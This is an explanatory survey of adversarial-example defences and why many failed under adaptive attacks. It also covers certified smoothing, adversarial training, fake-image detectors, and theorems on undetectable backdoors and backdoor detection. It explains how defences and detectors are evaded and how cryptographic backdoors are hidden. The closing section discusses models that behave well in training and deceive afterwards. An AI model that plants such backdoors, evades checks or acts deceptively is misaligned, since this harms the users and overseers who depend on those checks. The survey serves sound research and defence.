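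One of these defences was a detector from *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). It used principal components, which are directions ranked by how much ordinary pictures vary along them. For handwritten digits, an early component might distinguish round shapes from straight ones, while the late components are combinations of pixels that hardly vary. Hendrycks and Gimpel took a picture's position along each component and divided it by the usual spread of that position among ordinary pictures. The resulting numbers for the late components varied much more in adversarial pictures than in clean ones. The detector used only this variance, and it reliably separated the two kinds of picture.

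An MNIST picture is a digit in the middle of a blank field, so the pixels near the border are almost always empty. Carlini and Wagner found that the last 74 components accounted for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in these pictures. The detector divided by the spread, which is the square root of variance, so it was dividing by numbers on the order of 10⁻¹⁵, and even a faint mark near the border would produce an enormous value. The attacks in the original test left such marks because nothing in their design kept them away from the border. This made it seem that adversarial examples by their nature use directions that natural pictures do not.

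The detector did not work on the CIFAR-10 photographs, which fill the frame. On the digits, it failed once the alterations stayed in regions that ordinary digits also use. The blank border was a confounder, like the app stores in the DREBIN experiment. In a talk about the ten detectors, *Adversarial Examples are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner described the error as mistaking the artefacts of one attack for an intrinsic property of adversarial examples.

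Other detectors had different weaknesses. One was a second neural network that had learned to tell adversarial pictures from ordinary ones, but adversarial examples can fool that network too. Another ran randomly varied versions of the classifier and checked whether they agreed. The versions would all label an ordinary 7 as "7", but might label an altered one as 3, 2, 6 and 7. This also failed, because some alterations fool nearly all the versions in the same way. Still, randomness can force the attacker to make larger alterations, which the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) lists as one of the lessons from the ten detectors.

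*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged that attackers could get past their detectors and had already done so, and that they suggested combining several methods in future detectors. Combining methods helps only if an alteration that evades one detector tends to trigger another. A test can't show whether this happens if its attacks evade neither detector.

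### Nine defences at one conference

By 2018, designers usually tested their defences against stronger attacks that follow the slope for many steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, wanted to know how many of the new successes were due to gradient masking. They went through the papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and selected all nine defences that were claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full access to the model.

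Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call *obfuscated gradients*, which is gradient masking caused by a defence's design. Attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, all within the threat models that the designers had chosen. The other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, held up.

The designs hid the slope in three ways. Some included a step with no usable slope or a misleading one. Others changed the picture or the network at random, so the slope from one run was a poor guide to the next. The rest passed the picture through so many repeated computations that the slope shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large.

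Thermometer encoding, one of the six that fell completely, shows how this can happen to a defence with a different purpose. Its designers thought that networks were vulnerable because they respond too linearly to their inputs, so they replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. For example, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged but occasionally flips a digit. The encoding is therefore flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, and an algorithm that relies on a slope has none to follow. The network may also have become less linear, but the test could not show whether that helped. Without adversarial training, which the designers also suggested adding, the network's accuracy under the new attack was 0%.

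Three more of the six fell to 0% accuracy, and the last two to 5% and 9%. Those two classify CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, so guessing would get 10% right. The seventh defence still classified 55% of handwritten digits correctly, but Athalye and colleagues don't credit the idea behind it. In theory, an attack exists that would reduce its accuracy to 0%, but imperfections in the actual system prevented it from doing so.

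Carlini pointed out in his 2019 talk that the designers had made a serious effort and that most of their papers devoted about half their space to evaluation. He also compared the surviving defences with cryptography. Cryptographers aim for a system that an attacker has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of breaking, and consider it broken if the chance turns out to be 2⁻¹²⁷. In machine learning, he said, an attacker beats a good defence about half the time.

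### Thirteen defences that their designers had tried to break

The obvious remedy was for designers to try adaptive attacks on their own defences. Almost none did in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, and its attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. Most were no more robust than the model they were supposed to improve.

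Tramèr and colleagues broke these defences without new techniques. Their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, many of which had reused an attack built for an earlier defence without fitting it to the new one. Such an attack is called adaptive, but in practice it is close to a static test. Some defences combined many parts, and defeating one or two of them was often enough. Several designers had also added adversarial training and reported that the combination was stronger than either part, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. A model does not learn to correct its errors if the attack that supplies its training examples cannot find them.

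One of the thirteen defences was openly designed to protect the network by hiding its slope. It replaced a standard component of the network with a rule that keeps the k largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. A small change to the picture changes which activations are kept, so the output jumps and the slope becomes useless to an attacker. But the errors were still there, and a search that did not depend on the raw slope could find them.

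Other designers knew that gradient masking was a common mistake and argued that they had avoided it. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, wrote that their arguments were lengthy and wrong in every case. This worried him more than the failures themselves, because the defences were failing in the same way as those of 2018.

Athalye and colleagues had published a list of symptoms of masking, such as a one-step attack doing better than an attack with many steps, and had warned that the list might not cover every case. A designer who finds none of these symptoms has ruled out only the familiar forms of masking. If a new design hides the slope in an unfamiliar way, the designer can easily mistake the absence of symptoms for evidence that a good score is genuine.

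Tramèr and colleagues criticised the evidence for the thirteen defences. They did not claim that the ideas behind the defences were worthless, and said that some version of those ideas might improve robustness. Before submitting their paper, they contacted the designers of every defence. All acknowledged that the attacks worked except one group, which did not reply to the first message.

### Why weak tests reached print

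Carlini suggests three causes. First, evaluating a defence properly is difficult, especially for people from machine learning who have no experience of thinking like an attacker. The other two concern how conferences select papers and what researchers gain from them.

Each of the main conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 papers on defences, and too few reviewers knew how to judge them. Suppose 100 flawed defences arrive and reviewers catch 95. Readers then see only the other five, published with the conference's approval. Carlini thinks at least a few flawed defences get through each time by luck.

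Peer review may favour poorly tested defences over well-tested ones. Carlini complains that reviewers reject papers with modest results or a narrow threat model, and that in practice a defence has to claim high accuracy against every kind of attacker. Since weak attacks inflate scores, a conference that favours high scores will tend to favour weak tests too. This can happen even if the designers do nothing wrong. If twenty groups have equally poor defences and test them with varying skill, the group with the least effective attack reports the best result.

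Finally, designers have little incentive to break their own defences. Someone who spends six months on a defence and then finds an attack that breaks it has a negative result, which conferences rarely accept. Strong attacks also take time to develop, and people with limited time spend it on what reviewers require. Carlini did not believe that anyone sets out to do a bad evaluation, but he admitted that he had no solution.

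This explanation seems right for much of the record, but it does not fit distillation very well. Papernot and colleagues tested extensively and published a limitation of their theory alongside it. They stopped looking for better attacks largely because they believed their explanation and thought existing attacks were nearly as good as attacks could be. An incorrect explanation can do more harm than none if it persuades researchers to stop testing.

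Outsiders also have different incentives, because they can publish a successful attack on someone else's defence. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on distillation appeared within nine months of the original paper. But this work depended on very few people. Carlini was an author of every re-evaluation described here, so it matters how he and his colleagues chose their targets.

### Did the attackers pick easy targets?

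Athalye and colleagues had little choice about which defences to test in their 2018 study, because they examined every paper at the conference that met their criteria. They left out two defences with proofs and one that claimed only to withstand attackers without access to the model. They included one method that its designers had proposed for detecting adversarial examples, not as a defence as such. The result of seven failures out of nine therefore covers the whole group that met the criteria, although that group was small and came from a single year.

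For their 2020 study of thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers that each illustrated a distinct idea. When they expected two defences to fail in the same situations, they took only one, so their expectations about how defences might fail influenced the selection. They reported the results for every defence they had initially selected. This rules out the worst kind of selection, in which researchers attack thirty defences and publish only the thirteen successes, but it does not make the thirteen a random sample.

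Even a random sample of thirteen would have about a 5% chance of including no sound defences if a fifth of all published defences were sound, since 0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055. The study shows convincingly that designers' own adaptive tests can miss serious flaws, but it cannot show that nearly all published defences have such flaws.

Researchers who attack a defence and fail may have little to publish, in which case the literature understates how many defences survive. But the defences that Carlini and his colleagues attacked in 2018 and 2020 were probably better than the average proposal, because leading conferences had accepted all of them, and Carlini says that many defences that never get that far have obvious flaws.

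Commercial systems provide a check that does not depend on anyone's choice of defence, because their operators could adopt any that works. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tried to make six commercial models misidentify a person or overlook a sexual image, and their success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. They call robustness to altered pictures a largely unsolved problem for these systems, after thousands of papers on the subject. They did not test the published defences one by one, and operators may have rejected some for being too expensive or reducing accuracy. But if any of those defences had provided strong protection cheaply, attacks from 2016 would probably do much worse by now.

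## What happened when the reason for a success was found later?

The people who explained why defensive distillation scored so well also showed that it did not work. Later explanations have not always discredited the defence. Averaging a classifier's answers over random noise began as a rule of thumb and now has a proof to support it. Adversarial training has held up for years, although researchers still disagree about why it works. A detector of computer-generated pictures recognised the output of programs it had not been trained on, and the likely reason also gave an indication of when it would fail.

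### Random noise, from rule of thumb to theorem

Cohen and colleagues cite two groups who proposed techniques like randomized smoothing in 2017 and 2018 without proving that they worked. People had good reason to doubt these techniques, because some of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 also relied on random changes to the picture.

The first proof came from research on privacy. Differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics about a database without exposing anyone in it. It adds noise to the answers, so changing one record hardly changes how likely each answer is. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treated a picture as a database and its pixels as the records. If a small change to the pixels can hardly change how likely each noisy output is, it can hardly change the classifier's average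 scores either.

Suppose the noise is strong enough that an allowed alteration can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The answer is then safe if the average score of the leading class is higher than

e^(2ε) × (the runner-up's average score) + (1 + e^ε)δ.

The exponent contains 2ε because an alteration may both lower the leader's score and raise the runner-up's. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, the leader needs about 2.7 times the runner-up's score. Lecuyer and colleagues applied this to a large ImageNet network, which earlier certified defences could not handle.

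Their limit was too cautious, and Cohen and colleagues found the exact one for noise that follows a bell curve. With noise of strength σ = 0.5 and a leading class that wins 99% of the noisy copies, the answer cannot change within a distance of

σΦ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

The argument has four steps:

1. The noisy copies of a picture form a round cloud around it. Altering the picture moves the cloud by the size of the alteration but leaves its shape alone.
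2. The old and new clouds overlap. A classifier that gives the same answer on 99% of the old cloud must therefore also give it on a good part of the new one.
3. The worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the alteration. After an alteration of size d, the leading class's share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).
4. The answer stays the same as long as this share is above one half, which means as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

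In the example, the leading class keeps at least 91% of the copies after an alteration of size 0.5 and at least 63% after one of size 1. Cohen and colleagues also proved that this limit is the best possible if all we know about the classifier is how it votes on the noisy copies.

The guarantee is small compared with the total noise because the noise is spread over many directions, while the attacker uses only one. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and noise of strength 0.5 typically moves it a distance of about 194. Along the attacker's direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so an alteration of 1.16 is more than twice the typical noise there.

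### What the proof leaves out

The theorem measures alterations by straight-line distance, but attackers can use other measures. If someone changes every number in an ImageNet picture by one step out of 255, nobody will see the difference, but the total distance is about 1.5, which is over the limit of 1.16. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same, though it may well do so.

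Lecuyer and colleagues mention stickers, which change a few pixels a lot, and attacks whose size no such distance measures. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have extended smoothing to regions of other shapes but have also found a series of negative results about the method.

The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture to estimate the leading class's share, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. Even if the classifier puts all 100,000 copies in the same class, some doubt about the true share remains, so the largest certifiable distance is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in the example.

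If the user wants only an answer and no certificate, 100 copies are enough and take 0.15 seconds. The program then declines to answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of ordinary pictures in one test. An attacker can exploit this with an alteration just inside the limit, which may push the vote close to half and keep the program declining. This does not violate the theorem, but for a filter that lets undecided pictures through, it is as bad as a wrong answer.

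### Adversarial training and its objective

Adversarial training has no such theorem, but it has a clear objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the network's weights and S is the set of allowed alterations. The average measures how wrong the output is, in the worst case, after an allowed alteration. Carlini and colleagues also use this measure of weakness. The engineers look for the weights that minimize it.

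By definition, if training made this quantity almost zero, hardly any allowed alteration would fool the network. Since nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within the allowed limits and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the error, moving back inside the limits whenever it leaves them.

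They conjectured that no attack based on the slope would find alterations much worse than those PGD finds. To check this, they took a handful of pictures and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each one. The searches ended at alterations that were far apart, but the errors they caused were nearly the same size, with no outliers. The researchers admitted that isolated, much worse alterations might still exist.

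The objective also explained why earlier versions of adversarial training had disappointed. Engineers had often produced the training examples with a one-step attack. When the alterations were large, the network learned to recognise the narrow set of examples that this attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. The engineers had minimised a loss well below the true maximum in the objective.

On CIFAR-10, the network of Mądry and colleagues classified 45.8% of pictures correctly under their hardest attack, which could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. It classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network after ordinary training. The researchers called the robustness significant but far from satisfactory, published the network and invited others to attack it.

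In 2020, the public leaderboard RobustBench (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*) listed the model at 44.04% under a stronger set of attacks, some of which do not use the slope. Three years of work on attacks had lowered its score by less than two percentage points. In the same list, four other defences kept 1.35% or less, and the one that passes on only the k largest activations, which Tramèr and colleagues had also broken, kept 18.5%. This is good evidence for the conjecture about PGD, because a much better attack would have lowered the model's score much more.

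### What the objective does not explain

The objective describes what the engineers want from the network, but not why a network can achieve it or whether the result will carry over to new pictures.

Accuracy under attack often carries over poorly from training pictures to new ones. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed that it peaks partway through training on new pictures and then falls, while it keeps rising on the training pictures. This is called *robust overfitting*. Long training usually harms ordinary accuracy much less. Rice and colleagues also found that stopping at the peak matched nearly all the improvements other researchers had claimed for more elaborate versions of adversarial training. More data also seems to help, since the five leading models in RobustBench's 2020 list had all learned from extra pictures.

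The objective also gives no guarantee against alterations outside S. The accuracy of the model that Mądry and colleagues trained on handwritten digits dropped sharply once the alterations were slightly larger than those used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten robust models against several ways of measuring an alteration's size and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. An operator who expects attackers to rotate pictures or add stickers needs separate tests for those.

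Researchers disagree about the underlying cause. Mądry and colleagues focused mainly on the shape of the boundary between classes. A simple boundary may separate the original pictures but cut through the small regions of altered pictures around them. Separating whole regions takes a more complicated boundary. Their experiments support this explanation, since larger networks became more robust, while the smallest ones, when trained against PGD, assigned every picture to the same class.

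In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the cause lies in the data. Pictures, they said, contain patterns that predict the right answer but that people do not notice and an attacker can change with tiny alterations. They called these patterns *non-robust features*. On this view, an ordinary network uses them because they work, and adversarial training forces it to do without them.

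"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment with deliberately wrong labels. The researchers altered every training picture slightly so that an existing network classified it as the next class in the list, then gave it that label. To a person, every picture looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled as frogs, for example. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified about 44% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. If it had learned the shapes that people see, it would have been wrong nearly every time. The invisible alterations must therefore have contained information that is also useful for classifying ordinary pictures.

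This account explains why making a network robust lowers its accuracy, since a network that gives up useful patterns will make more mistakes. But it does not cover every case. In a published reply, Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing about ordinary pictures. At least some adversarial examples therefore seem to be plain errors of one network.

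Another account treats adversarial examples as ordinary errors that happen to be close to the original picture. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) connected them with mistakes on noisy pictures, and the arithmetic is the same as for smoothing. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of copies with noise of strength 0.1, and its boundary is roughly flat. An attacker who chooses the direction of the change could then find an error only 0.23 away, while a typical noisy copy of an ImageNet picture is about 39 away. On this view, adversarial examples will remain until networks make almost no mistakes on noisy pictures.

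These accounts are largely compatible. A network's boundary may run close to most pictures because the network relies on fragile patterns. But none of the accounts lets engineers predict how robust a given network will be after training, so they still have to attack it to find out.

### How robust are the best models?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses RobustBench to compare 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The most robust model for CIFAR-10, again with changes of up to 8 steps, classified 75.28% of pictures correctly under attack and 93.6% without one. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model with the same architecture first, so the ranking is uncertain. Models have improved considerably since 2017, but an attacker can still defeat the leading one on about a quarter of these very small pictures.

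The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Part of this gap comes from differences in architecture. Bunzel found an average gap of 7.6 percentage points between robust models and ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, compared with 12.0 points between robust models and the best ordinary model.

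Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, suggests choosing the model with the higher accuracy on the expected mixture of attacked and ordinary inputs. Suppose an ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures and no attacked ones right, and let q be the share of attacked pictures. The robust model does better overall if

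75.28q > 5.9(1 − q),

which means that q must be above about 7%. This assumes that all mistakes are equally costly. For a system that controls access to a building, one successful attack may matter more than thousands of harmless rejections, and the robust model could be the better choice at a much lower q.Goodfellow also had a basic reservation about such scores. He called the game of small alterations a toy problem, useful for research because it is clear and hard, but not a model of most real attacks. A real attacker can submit any picture that works and has no reason to start from a photograph in a test collection. The leaderboard measures progress at the game, which is worth knowing, but it gives little idea of how a system would do against such a person.

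### A detector that recognised unfamiliar generators

Adversarial training has stayed useful though no one has fully explained why it works. Detectors of generated pictures were surprisingly successful, but a partial explanation showed why that success might not last.

In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether one detector could recognise pictures from many generators. In earlier research, detectors trained on one generator had often done no better than guessing on another. They kept the design deliberately simple, training a standard image classifier on 720,000 pictures, half real and half made by ProGAN, a generator that had learned to produce 20 kinds of object and scene. They then tested the classifier on 11 generators, including ProGAN.

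During training, they blurred some pictures at random or compressed them as JPEG files. The scores below are average precision, which is computed by ranking the pictures from most to least suspicious, noting at each fake what share of the pictures so far are fake, and averaging these shares. With equal numbers of real and fake pictures, guessing gives about 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

| Generator | No blur or compression in training | Each applied with 10% probability | Each applied with 50% probability |
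|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 96.3 | 99.6 | 98.5 |
| BigGAN | 72.2 | 84.5 | 88.2 |
| GauGAN | 67.0 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| IMLE (street scenes from a video game) | 90.3 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| SAN (sharpens small pictures) | 93.6 | 70.5 | 63.9 |
| DeepFake (swaps faces) | 98.2 | 89.0 | 66.3 |
| Average of all 11 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |

Blurring and compressing the training pictures helped the detector with most generators, even though the test pictures had neither. More variety in the training data also helped, raising the average score from 81.3 with 2 kinds of object to 91.4 with 16. Cutting the number of pictures while keeping all the kinds did much less harm. StyleGAN2 appeared after the researchers had written their paper, and the detector scored 99.1 on its pictures without retraining.

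### Traces of enlargement

All 11 generators first compute a small grid of numbers and then enlarge it in stages, which engineers call *upsampling*. A simplified example shows how this can leave a trace. The network lengthens a row of identical values, 5, 5, 5, by inserting zeros to get 5, 0, 5, 0, 5. It then fills each gap with a weighted sum of its two neighbours. If both weights are 0.5, the gaps become 5 and the row is even, but if they are 0.48, the gaps become 4.8 and the row alternates between 5 and 4.8. A person would not notice this, but a classifier can learn to recognise such a regular pattern anywhere in a picture.

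Wang and colleagues looked for these patterns by removing the coarse content of the pictures and measuring which regular repetitions remained. For most generators, they found dots and lines that real photographs did not have. They also ranked the fakes by how likely the detector rated them to be fake. For most generators, this ranking had little relation to how realistic the pictures looked, so the detector was probably using low-level traces rather than visible mistakes.

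The explanation has gaps, however. ProGAN, the source of all the fake training pictures, left relatively few of the regular patterns. The detector still recognised ProGAN pictures perfectly after they were blurred, so it cannot have depended only on fine detail. The researchers also could not explain why blur and compression in training made the detector so much worse at recognising swapped faces.

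Even so, they drew the right practical conclusion. They expected the detector to work on new generators that used similar building blocks, but warned that this might not last and put "for now" in the title. The detector was already no better than guessing on faces reshaped with Photoshop, which involves no generator. In *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020) tested detectors on unfamiliar generators, unfamiliar data and processed pictures, and concluded that they were not yet robust enough for real use.

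Forgers also need only one picture to pass, an advantage that average precision does not reflect. If a detector misses 5% of fakes at random, someone who generates 50 has about a 92% chance of getting at least one through.

### After the generators changed

Within a few years, diffusion models had replaced the older designs in most popular image generators. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, found that detectors trained on the older generators labelled most diffusion pictures as real. They argued that such a detector learns what one family of fakes looks like and treats everything else as real, including other kinds of fakes.

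The upsampling account predicted trouble of this sort but not its exact form. Many diffusion systems also enlarge a small grid at the end, so they leave such traces too, but the traces differ enough that the old detector misses them. Ojha and colleagues got much better results from a network that had learned to match pictures with captions and had never been trained to find fakes, though nobody had fully explained that success either.

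Some later detectors scored well because of a flaw in their data. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt and colleagues, 2024) examined GenImage, a large collection for training and testing detectors. Its real pictures were JPEG files, while its generated ones were in a lossless format, and experiments showed that detectors were using signs of compression to tell them apart. After the researchers removed this difference and a similar one in picture size, two standard detectors improved by more than 11 percentage points on unfamiliar generators. The shortcut had raised scores within the collection but kept the detectors from learning anything more useful.

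Fakes that circulate online remain hard to catch. Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected such fakes from 2024 for *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, and the AUROC of publicly available image detectors was 45% lower on them than on older test collections. A drop of that size would take a detector from a perfect score of 1 to 0.55, barely better than guessing. In *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2025) used pictures from 4,803 generators and found that detectors trained on a greater variety of generators coped better with unfamiliar ones. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues had seen when they varied the kinds of object, but it also means that someone has to keep collecting pictures from new generators.

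### Where one could trust each defence afterwards

The proof for randomized smoothing means that its users no longer have to worry about cleverer attacks within the certified distance. The remaining risk is that a real attacker will use an alteration the distance does not cover. Whether that could happen depends on the application, and users can often work it out without knowing anything about neural networks.

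Operators who use adversarial training still have to worry about better attacks. The training objective narrows down where to look for them, because any weakness within the threat model must be an alteration that the search during training failed to find. After years of searches for such alterations, the 2017 model seems unlikely to fail suddenly within its threat model. There is no comparable evidence for relying on it against other kinds of alteration.

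The detector of generated pictures was at risk even without an attacker. People adopted new generators because the pictures were better, and these generators happened to leave different traces. The upsampling explanation is the least complete of these, but in 2019 it already gave operators good reason to retest the detector whenever a generator with a new design appeared.

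## How can a detector work when none is guaranteed to?

Randomized smoothing has a proof behind it, but for backdoor detectors theorists have mostly proved negative results, showing that some backdoors escape every detector that runs in a reasonable time. Yet backdoor detectors often do well in tests. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern the worst backdoor anyone could build, because the tests use only backdoors that people have built.

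### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The bank can check the program's accuracy on applications it held back. But the firm may have kept a way to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it could sell this service to applicants.

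The idea comes from digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update came from them. The company computes a signature for each update with a secret key and publishes a second key, which lets anyone check a signature but does not help them make one. Someone without the secret key could try signatures for a lifetime and never find one that passes.

The firm can hide such a check in the loan program. The program treats a few digits of each application as a possible signature for the rest. Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid one, so the program handles them properly. If the firm signs an application, the check succeeds and the program approves the loan. The bank could run millions of test applications without seeing this happen.

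Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions of the result. In one, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model, and nobody without the secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model and the original give different outputs. Someone who reads the model's description might still notice a signature check, which a model without a backdoor would not need.

The other version hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the prescribed method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers that method uses. The researchers proved this for networks with a single hidden layer of random features, and left open whether the result extends to other popular training methods.

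Both proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, as much of modern cryptography does. If the assumptions hold, nobody can certify that an arbitrary model has no backdoor by inspecting it once before use.

Users may still be able to protect themselves from a backdoor they can't detect. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that averaging a model's answers over copies of an input with random noise added, much as in randomized smoothing, neutralises a backdoor triggered by changes that are small compared with the noise. But a trainer who knows how much noise the user will add can prepare a backdoor that uses larger changes.

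### A game between an attacker and a defender

Inspecting each input as it arrives might be easier, because the defender then sees the trigger when an attacker uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The functions in the game answer yes or no to every input, and both the original and the backdoored function must come from a fixed class, such as the functions a network of a certain design can compute. The game also fixes a small number ε in advance.

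1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function f and decides how likely each input is.
2. Chance picks the trigger, in the same way as it picks ordinary inputs.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function f*. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the function in full and run it on other random inputs, and must then say which pair it is.

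Guessing wins half the time. Whether the defender can do better depends heavily on the order of the steps.

Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, and each function in the class returns yes for exactly one of them. The attacker chooses the function that returns yes for input 17, and then input 402,816 is randomly selected as the trigger. To change the answer there from no to yes, the attacker has to switch to the function that returns yes only for 402,816. The defender can therefore flag every input that gets a yes. With the original function, this would cause a false alarm on only one input in a million.

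If the attacker sees the trigger before choosing either function, they can choose an original that returns yes on the trigger and a backdoored function that returns yes on some other input, picked at random. Either way, the defender receives a function that returns yes on one random input, along with a second, unrelated input, so no method can beat guessing. The attacker has in effect removed a backdoor from the original, which the defender cannot distinguish from inserting one.

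The same problem arises if the attacker chooses the trigger. The attacker could take two functions that nearly always agree, choose as the trigger an input where they differ, and call either function the original. A random trigger prevents this because the original function is already fixed and probably does nothing unusual at that input.

### How rare the changes must be

The first theorem uses the *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, to measure how varied a class of functions is. The VC dimension is the largest number d for which functions in the class can produce all 2^d possible patterns of answers on some set of d inputs.

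A simple class of rules labels every number above some threshold "yes" and all others "no". A threshold of 4 labels the input 5 "yes" and a threshold of 6 labels it "no", so both patterns are possible for that input. But no threshold labels 5 "yes" and 8 "no", so the VC dimension of this class is 1. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of adjustable weights, according to the Alignment Research Center's less technical explanation of the results, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

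Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with a probability of

1 − (a constant) × dε,

or one half if that is larger. The constant varies only within fixed limits. Detection therefore becomes nearly certain if, and only if, ε is small compared with 1/d.

Suppose the VC dimension, d, is one million. If the attacker may change a 1/d share of the answers, or one in a million, the defender can only guess. The attacker takes a million inputs for which every pattern of answers is possible, makes them equally likely, and chooses each answer by coin toss. They then reverse the answer at the trigger. The resulting pattern is still random, so the defender cannot tell that an answer was reversed.

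If the attacker may change only one answer in a billion, the method in the proof loses at most about 15dε = 1.5% of the time. At one in 100 million, it loses at most about 15% of the time.

Rarer changes are easier to catch because the attacker has to stay within the class, and few functions in the class, if any, differ from the original on the trigger and almost nowhere else. Those that do tend to be strange, and the defender can exploit that.

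### Copying the function and taking a vote

The defender's method is distillation, here meaning that new functions learn to imitate the given one, followed by a vote. In the case of one changed answer in a billion, it works as follows:

1. The defender draws about 200 million random inputs and records the given function's answers.
2. They fit a new function from the class to these answers and ask it about the suspicious input.
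3. They repeat this many times with new random inputs and take the majority answer.
4. If the majority disagrees with the given function, they flag the input as a trigger.

Suppose the given function has a backdoor. A sample of 200 million inputs has at most about a 20% chance of including any of the changed answers. Most samples are therefore exactly what the original function would have produced, and the new functions learned from them imitate the original. A sample of this size is also large enough to learn from when the VC dimension is one million. The best learning method gets at most about 0.5% of random inputs wrong, and the trigger is a random input. Some votes will be wrong because their samples included changed answers, but the others will nearly always outnumber them.

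The sample has to be large enough to learn from and small enough to contain none of the changes. Both are possible only when ε is far below 1/d, which explains the form of the theorem.

### When the defender has limited time

In its exact form, this method takes exponential time, so nobody could use it on a large network. Under cryptographic assumptions, the second theorem of Christiano and colleagues rules out any efficient detector that does noticeably better than guessing against every attacker who can use any circuit of moderate size. This class of circuits is rich enough to compute roughly what neural networks can.

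The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. They change its answer only at the trigger, then scramble the program with *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which ensures that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. The defender would have to know the original answer at the trigger to notice the change, and without the key either answer looks equally likely.

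For simpler classes of functions, the defender can win quickly. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class, the defender can use that algorithm for the copying step. Decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, require no learning when all inputs are equally likely. The defender follows the input through the tree once and flags it if it passes through unusually many questions.

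This works because each question splits the inputs in half, so very few inputs reach the end of a long branch. If two trees disagree on only a tiny share of inputs, the trigger must be on a long branch in at least one of them. The trigger was picked at random after the attacker had chosen the original tree, so it is unlikely to be on a long branch in that tree. In a tree with 1,000 end points, fewer than one random input in a million goes through 30 or more questions. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence *mechanistic* because it examines how the function reaches its answer. They have few examples of such defences and want more research on them.

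### Do the theorems apply to deceptive models?

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors because they were interested in models that might behave well during training and badly afterwards. In the game's terms, f would be an honest model, f* a deceptive one, and the trigger a situation that shows training is over.

They doubt that their successful defence would carry over to deceptive models. When such a model misbehaves depends on its own reasoning about whether it is in training, rather than on chance. The new models that the defender trains might also become deceptive, since a similar learning process produced the first one, and a majority vote among them would then be worth little.

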